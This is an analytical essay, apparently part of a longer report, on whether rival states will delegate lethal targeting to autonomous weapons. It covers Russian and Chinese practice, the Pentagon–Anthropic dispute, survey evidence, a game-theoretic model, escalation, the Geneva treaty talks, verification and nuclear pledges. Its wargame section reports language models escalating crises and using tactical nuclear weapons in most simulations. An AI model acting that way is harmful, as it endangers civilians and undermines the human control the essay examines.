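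China's army displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but a parade can't show what their software is allowed to do without human approval. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to check against its doctrine. The evidence of delegation is weaker for China, the rival that most worries American planners, than for Russia.

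### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that the weapons be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and according to Small Wars Journal, it is unclear about what is appropriate where jamming cuts communications. The Pentagon can also change the directive without asking Congress, because it is internal policy.

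American officials have used China to justify building more autonomous systems. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of them within two years. She said it would help counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. A drone built under the plan can still require an operator's approval, but Chinese planners cannot easily tell whether it does.

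A dispute with the AI company Anthropic then drew public attention to the limits of American policy. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to companies including Anthropic. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that worked without human involvement, but insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

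The government refused the restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company's products from defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that in August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

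The dispute is evidence about what the Pentagon wants to be free to do, but it does not show that Claude or any other general-purpose model has selected and attacked a target without approval. A government might refuse a supplier's limits because it plans to break them, or because it does not want a company to decide what its forces may do. Foreign observers can't easily tell which motive matters more, and a Russian or Chinese official who wanted money for autonomous weapons could cite the refusal either way.

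### Whether authoritarian states delegate more readily

Authoritarian governments may face fewer consequences for a machine's mistakes. No independent court or press forces them to explain a strike on a petrol station, and voters cannot remove them for it. In the delegation game, this lowers r, the penalty for machine errors. The fear of coups that Hill and Gerras described may also lead these governments to hand more decisions to machines.

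Such rulers also have reasons to hold back. A weapon that acts without a fresh order could start a fight the ruler does not want. Officers who fear punishment may hide the weapon's failures, so the government could learn too late that the software does not work. Machines cannot plot against the ruler, but someone who gained access to their software could redirect thousands of weapons at once, which would be harder to do with thousands of soldiers.

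Russia shows that a government can keep tight political control while delegating some decisions to machines. Putin has placed AI policy under a presidential commission whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the security service. But his defence minister has also praised "garage-level" drone production, and small drones with no link to an operator choose targets at the end of their flight. Letting a drone choose between two fuel tanks does not threaten the president's authority as letting software decide whether to attack a NATO base would, and nothing in the Russian record suggests that he has delegated a decision of that second kind.

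The pattern of delegation in Ukraine, Russia and China fits wartime pressure better than authoritarian rule, although three countries are too few to separate the two causes. Ukraine is a democracy with a ban on letting machines kill people, yet its forces may have done so before Russia's did. Both countries are fighting for high stakes under heavy jamming. China is authoritarian but at peace, and has no known case of such an attack.

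### How each side can believe the other has gone first

Wreckage can prove that nobody was steering a drone if it has no antenna or other link, because an operator could not have approved its final target. Finding an antenna doesn't prove that somebody was steering, since the software might still attack without waiting for a signal. An update could remove the approval step from every drone in a unit without changing the hardware. Autonomous weapons may also leave no operator logs or video, so even the force that used them may struggle to reconstruct an attack.

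Ambiguous evidence can still change a decision. Suppose a state thinks it 50% likely that its rival has delegated, and its engineers then find an AI module in a captured drone. They would expect to find one 90% of the time if the rival had delegated. They would also expect one 40% of the time if it had not, since the same module can guide a drone to a target that a person has chosen. The probability that the rival has delegated becomes

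(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 69%.

Finding a single module is therefore enough to raise the probability past the two-thirds threshold for delegating in the version of the game with two stable outcomes. If modules were equally common in both kinds of drone, finding one would leave the probability at 50%. So an analyst needs to know how often a rival that had kept its operators would use the same part, which may be very often for a cheap computer like the Jetson Orin.

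The people who supply the evidence have their own interests. A manufacturer may exaggerate autonomy to win orders, as Kronshtadt appears to have done. A government may hide its own use of autonomy to avoid blame, or publicise an enemy's use to gain support. Small Wars Journal argues that disputed and misunderstood claims can influence doctrine and purchasing long before anyone settles the facts. In 2021 a United Nations panel described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya as programmed to attack without a data link. Headlines announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon, although the panel had not established that those drones killed anyone.

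When each side cites the other's progress to justify its own work, caution can look like falling behind. Beskrestnov said in an interview that Russia was ahead of Ukraine in AI-powered drones, and that Ukraine would need a way to fly its own long-range drones without satellite navigation. Russian engineers can cite Ukraine's tests in Crimea to make a similar case. Each side is building some of what the other fears, so this process can continue without either side lying.

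### What the public accepts when a rival goes first

A rival's example may also help governments win public support for delegating decisions to machines. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published a survey experiment on American attitudes to autonomous weapons. With no added context, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among respondents who first read that the weapons would protect American troops, and among those who first read that other countries were developing them.

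The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as telling a university audience that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries already have the technology. His data don't fully support that claim. Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, pointed out in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that half of his respondents stayed strongly opposed even when he asked them to assume the weapons were necessary and effective. She also objected that he had tested arguments for the weapons but none about civilian deaths or machines going out of control.

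Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He wanted to learn whether context changes opinions, not to measure the public's conscience, and he acknowledged that his sample did not represent the population. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that a rival's weapons can change opinions, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

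Later surveys found a shift in the same direction. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled weapons. Support rose from 39% to 53% if another country was developing them, and strong support roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The question covered AI-enabled weapons in general, including those that wait for a person's approval, so the result does not show majority support for removing human approval.

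*AI on the Battlefield?* tested the idea again in an experiment with 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals were developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. The authors attribute this to concern for security, but an ally's weapons are not an obvious threat. Some respondents may find a weapon more acceptable when other countries have it, in which case each state that delegates decisions to machines makes it easier for its allies to do the same.

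Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that earlier experiments surveyed mostly Americans and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Britain and the United States. In every country, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared that adversaries would have it and their own country would not.

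Public opinion therefore does little to limit delegation when a government can point to a rival, whether or not the rival delegated first. It need not prevent restraint either. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, competition from other countries raised support for the weapons but did not change support for international cooperation to limit them.

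## Whether escalation risk or agreement can limit delegation

Governments could still limit how much they delegate, despite competition. Arms-control writers who argue this accept that the need for speed gives each state a reason to remove people. But they think full delegation would endanger the states that adopted it, so rivals have a shared reason to restrain one another. In the delegation game, harm from a state's own machines counts towards r, and the extra harm when two automated forces meet counts towards s. An agreement could add a penalty for delegating first.

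### Two accounts of the danger

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, predicts an arms race in autonomous weapons because autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can copy or steal, and because civilian companies already sell many of the parts cheaply. Any state's lead would therefore be short.

They also expect crises to become more dangerous. If two autonomous swarms are close together, the one that waits may be destroyed before it can fire, so its programmers have reason to make it react within a split second. It might then mistake glinting sunlight for a rocket's flame and start a battle that neither government wanted. Engineers cannot test for this, because rival armed forces do not let their software train together.

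Michael Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examines two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and less human control over choices in battle, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports his warning that fighting at machine speed could bring a quicker victory or a quicker defeat. A government that fears quick defeat may feel it has to strike first.

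Altmann and Sauer think an arms race is very likely if a leading state deploys autonomous weapons, and they want a binding ban. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is too little evidence to settle how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. He favours smaller steps that build confidence between rivals.

Altmann and Sauer concede that their escalation mechanisms would not operate against an enemy without autonomous weapons, so s applies in the game only when both states delegate and does not deter a state that expects to be the only one. Their better reply is that its rival would soon delegate too. In the first row of the earlier table, a state scores 2 while it alone delegates and −3 once its rival has followed. Mutual restraint scores 0, so delegating first is better only if the lead lasts more than 60% of the time the state cares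 about. Over ten years of rivalry, copied software could easily end the lead sooner than that. But this may not deter a government that expects to win a war in a week, because it may care only about that week.

### Runaway software and the 2010 flash crash

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's, so each round of changes raised both prices by nearly 27%. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

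Weapons that answer fire could do the same. Suppose one side's software fires a shots for every shot it receives, and the other side's fires b. An exchange that begins with one mistaken shot dies out only if

a × b < 1.

If a single shot starts an exchange in which both sides fire 1.5 shots for each one received, and each reply takes two seconds, the fifteenth reply comes after 30 seconds and contains about 438 shots. If one side cuts its ratio to 0.6, the product of the two ratios falls to 0.9 and the exchange ends after about 25 shots in all, even if the other side changes nothing. But the restrained side leaves two shots in five unanswered, which would hurt it if the attack were real.

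Stock markets can stop such spirals by pausing trading automatically. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which JCN 1/18 cites, automated high-speed trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. US regulators later reported that an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, after which its price steadied and began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong, but it broke the chain of reactions. People had made the decision to pause earlier, when they wrote the rule.

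Such a rule, known as a circuit breaker, is an agreed slowdown. A trader who stopped alone could lose money to those who kept trading, but a halt stops everyone at once, so nobody falls behind by obeying it. The exchange can enforce the halt because every order passes through its computers.

Altmann and Sauer point out that circuit breakers depend on an authority, such as an exchange, that can impose shared rules, and no such authority stands above rival states. Two governments could agree that their weapons would pause for 30 seconds on a signal, but each could gain by firing during the pause, and an enemy might forge the signal. If only one side paused, its loss would be something like l, the loss from being outpaced. A state can still build limits into its own weapons, as the side that cut its reply ratio did, but it must accept the disadvantage alone.

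### What wargames and simulations have found

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND report on a wargame in which human players used AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying, because a commander who increases autonomy as a threat also leaves less time to prevent an accident.

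Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory. One wargame can show how escalation might happen but not how often it would, and the game's rules determine how its machines behave. Based on the wider study, they expect machines to be worse than people at understanding rivals' signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. If so, s would be high even when every weapon worked as its designers intended.

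In more recent simulations, Kenneth Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing heads of government in a nuclear crisis. He reports in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but the models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the simulations.

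League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

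League and Dawson suspect that the models escalate because of the goals they are given, not because of a tendency of their own. They cannot tell which difference mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. Even if they are right, their result is not very reassuring, because armed forces usually give their commanders objectives.

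Neither 2026 simulation had people play the same crisis for comparison, either. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions. A model that escalates may therefore be imitating what people would do in the same game, where no real cities are at risk.

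These simulations are relevant to whether AI should advise a cabinet or choose a state's aims. They provide little evidence about two swarms that collide over a strait, because a drone's targeting software does not decide nuclear policy or deliberate over several turns. The best evidence on that danger is still the RAND game, the financial markets and accidents such as those involving Patriot missiles.

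Delegation could also make governments more willing to start wars deliberately. The RAND doctoral dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) models two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons might encourage an attack by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefit, though none of these effects is certain. The author also tested whether robotic weapons would make Russians more willing to support an intervention, and found no significant effect.

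### The Geneva talks in November 2026

An agreement could give states some of what an exchange gives traders, if enough states joined and obeyed it. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

Pressure for binding rules grew during 2026. The UN and the Red Cross issued a warning in August, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set the end of the year as his deadline for starting negotiations. In the autumn, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. No single state can veto such a resolution, but it is not binding.

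The Convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that day that Russia had held it up with a dispute over observers' rights. Guterres asked delegates by video for a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate one within a year. Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

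The talks on a binding treaty collapsed early on 21 November after Russian objections, because the Convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision. The members instead told negotiators "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Negotiators have until 2028. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Russia will be able to block a treaty in 2028 as it did in 2026.

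The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. In 2023 the United States had voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which called for a report rather than a treaty. Russia voted against the resolution.

China abstained in that vote. A treaty that used its 2018 definition would exempt almost every weapon now in use or being tested.

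Britain voted for the 2023 resolution, but earlier British governments considered existing humanitarian law sufficient and resisted a new treaty. The Foreign Office said in October 2026 that it promotes "safe, legal and ethical" military AI, which would fit either position.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither. A treaty without the main rival can still influence behaviour in quiet times, but it can lose members when the threat from that rival grows. The mine treaty discouraged the use of mines for years, including by some states outside it. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave it because they feared Russia and thought they might need mines to stop an invasion.

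### The verification problem

Even a treaty that every major power signed would be hard to verify, because the same hardware can wait for human approval or attack without it. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference may be one checkbox on an operator's screen. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to learn whether a weapon needs approval to attack, they would have to read its software, and no state is likely to let them. Even if one did, its engineers could remove the approval requirement within minutes after the inspectors left.

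Altmann and Sauer propose checking what a force has done instead of what it could do. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that recorded its sensor data and every exchange with its operator. After a suspicious attack, the accused state would give the encrypted record to an international body, which would check whether a person had decided to attack.

If a state sent the body a digital fingerprint of each record soon after the attack, inspectors could check whether the state had edited the record before handing it over. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the record's contents, but an edited record would no longer match it. Inspectors could ask for a random sample of records. If 2% of a force's attacks had no approval, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 87% of the time.

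That calculation assumes that every weapon carries a working box and that the state reports every attack. A drone like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 usually destroys itself, and without a link it cannot transmit its record first. A log could also record that an officer pressed a button but not whether she had time to think, so nominal control could pass for real control. And logs give no advance warning of a breach. A state that cheats on a missile treaty may need years to build the missiles, but a state could switch its whole force to unsupervised mode in an afternoon, even after obeying an autonomy treaty for ten years.

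The delegation game shows how good the checks would have to be. Let q be the chance that others detect a state that delegates first, and P the penalty they then impose. Delegating first stops paying when

q × P > g − r.

In the first row of the table, g − r is 2. A penalty of 2.3 is enough if the chance of detection is 87%, but the penalty has to exceed 10 if the chance is 20%. Verification can therefore be imperfect if the penalty is heavy. But the states most likely to delegate are also among the hardest to punish. Russia, for example, has kept fighting through years of sanctions.

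### Limits that a rival can observe

The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. A rival could check some of these limits without access to the software. For example, it could use radar to track where a drone is, even though it could not tell whether the drone was waiting for approval.

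If two states kept their swarms at least 25 kilometres back from a disputed line, drones flying at 50 metres a second would need almost 17 minutes to cover the 50 kilometres between them. That is long enough for a commander to telephone the other side and ask what is happening. Jet-powered drones like the Geran-4 would cut the time to five or six minutes. The rule would restore some of the time that fast software removes, and each state could see at once if the other broke it.

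States have agreed to similar rules before. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to limit how closely and aggressively their ships and aircraft could manoeuvre around each other, without weapons inspections. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on that one, which would give rivals a forum to share information about where they deploy AI-enabled systems. It could help two governments avoid a war neither wanted, though it would not stop a government intent on fighting. He also points to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative of 2023 that 60 countries have endorsed, including Britain but not Russia or China.

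Altmann and Sauer consider a more ambitious agreement, in which the leading military powers would keep their swarms from interacting and bar autonomous weapons from attacking nuclear forces. They doubt any state would accept it, because each would give up too much military capability. They also reject voluntary codes of conduct as a substitute for a ban, because a code that only restates existing law does nothing to slow the fighting. Their preferred model is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which outlawed one use of lasers and left other uses alone. Armies had less to lose from that ban because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy soldier.

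### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

The major powers have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep people in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz's list of states that have made such statements does not include Russia.

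The main reason for these pledges is the harm a mistake could do. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors it was a malfunction. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. A future officer might also trust such a system too much to dismiss a false alarm as Petrov did.

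The pledges also require a state to give up little if it can absorb an attack and then retaliate, for example with submarines that the enemy cannot find, because it gains little by launching a few minutes sooner. Horowitz argues that the more confident a government is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces dangerously. The Soviet Union, which was less confident, built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond.

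Nobody can verify the pledges, and they allow automation around the decision. A president might choose freely but have only a machine's warning to go on. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that careful use of automation could also help by making nuclear operations more reliable and giving leaders more time in a crisis.

Autonomy in conventional weapons could weaken the pledges on nuclear weapons, even though the pledges don't cover conventional ones. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous systems to offer new ways of threatening submarines that carry nuclear missiles. If swarms of underwater drones could track those submarines, the submarines' owner would lose confidence that it could retaliate and would have more reason to automate its response. A state could thus keep its own pledge while making its rival's harder to keep.

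### Restraint when others may cheat

Hill and Gerras doubt that arms control will stop autonomous weapons, and they could cite the game as support. A state that keeps its teams while its rival secretly delegates scores −6, the worst result in the game's first row. A state that honored an agreement would therefore be at a disadvantage if its rival cheated, and because compliance is hard to verify, it might not discover the cheating until the war began.

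The objection is sound wherever l is greater than r + s, because a state whose rival has delegated then does better to follow. Where l is smaller than r + s, the state does better to keep its teams even after its rival has delegated. If g is also smaller than r, it gains nothing by delegating first either, so it has reason to hold back whatever its rival does, even without a treaty or inspections. Nuclear launch is the clearest example. For a state that can retaliate anyway, g and l are both small, while r includes the chance of starting a nuclear war by accident. Such a state should keep people in control even if it knows that its rival has not.

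Other, smaller restraints also benefit the side that adopts them. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces faster than people could intervene, which gives commanders a selfish reason to keep someone able to stop the weapons. Limiting how many shots a weapon fires in reply can end an escalating exchange even if the enemy has no such limit. Requiring a leader's approval before attacking a nuclear power's warning radars protects the state that adopts the rule, because the rival could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and strike that state's cities.

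Missile defence is at the other extreme. A ship that waits for approval may sink, while a gun that fires only at fast incoming objects makes few serious mistakes, so l is large and r is small. No navy is likely to give up automatic fire against missiles, and a treaty that required navies to do so would probably fail. The German government has long opposed weapons beyond human control, yet its navy's ships carry automated missile defences.

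Agreement matters most where each state would prefer that both hold back but cannot safely do so alone. Examples include drones that hunt for targets behind enemy lines and swarms on either side of a tense border. The border swarms are easier to regulate because each side can see where the other's drones are. Until someone finds the wreckage, a rival can check almost nothing about a drone that crosses the front under radio silence.
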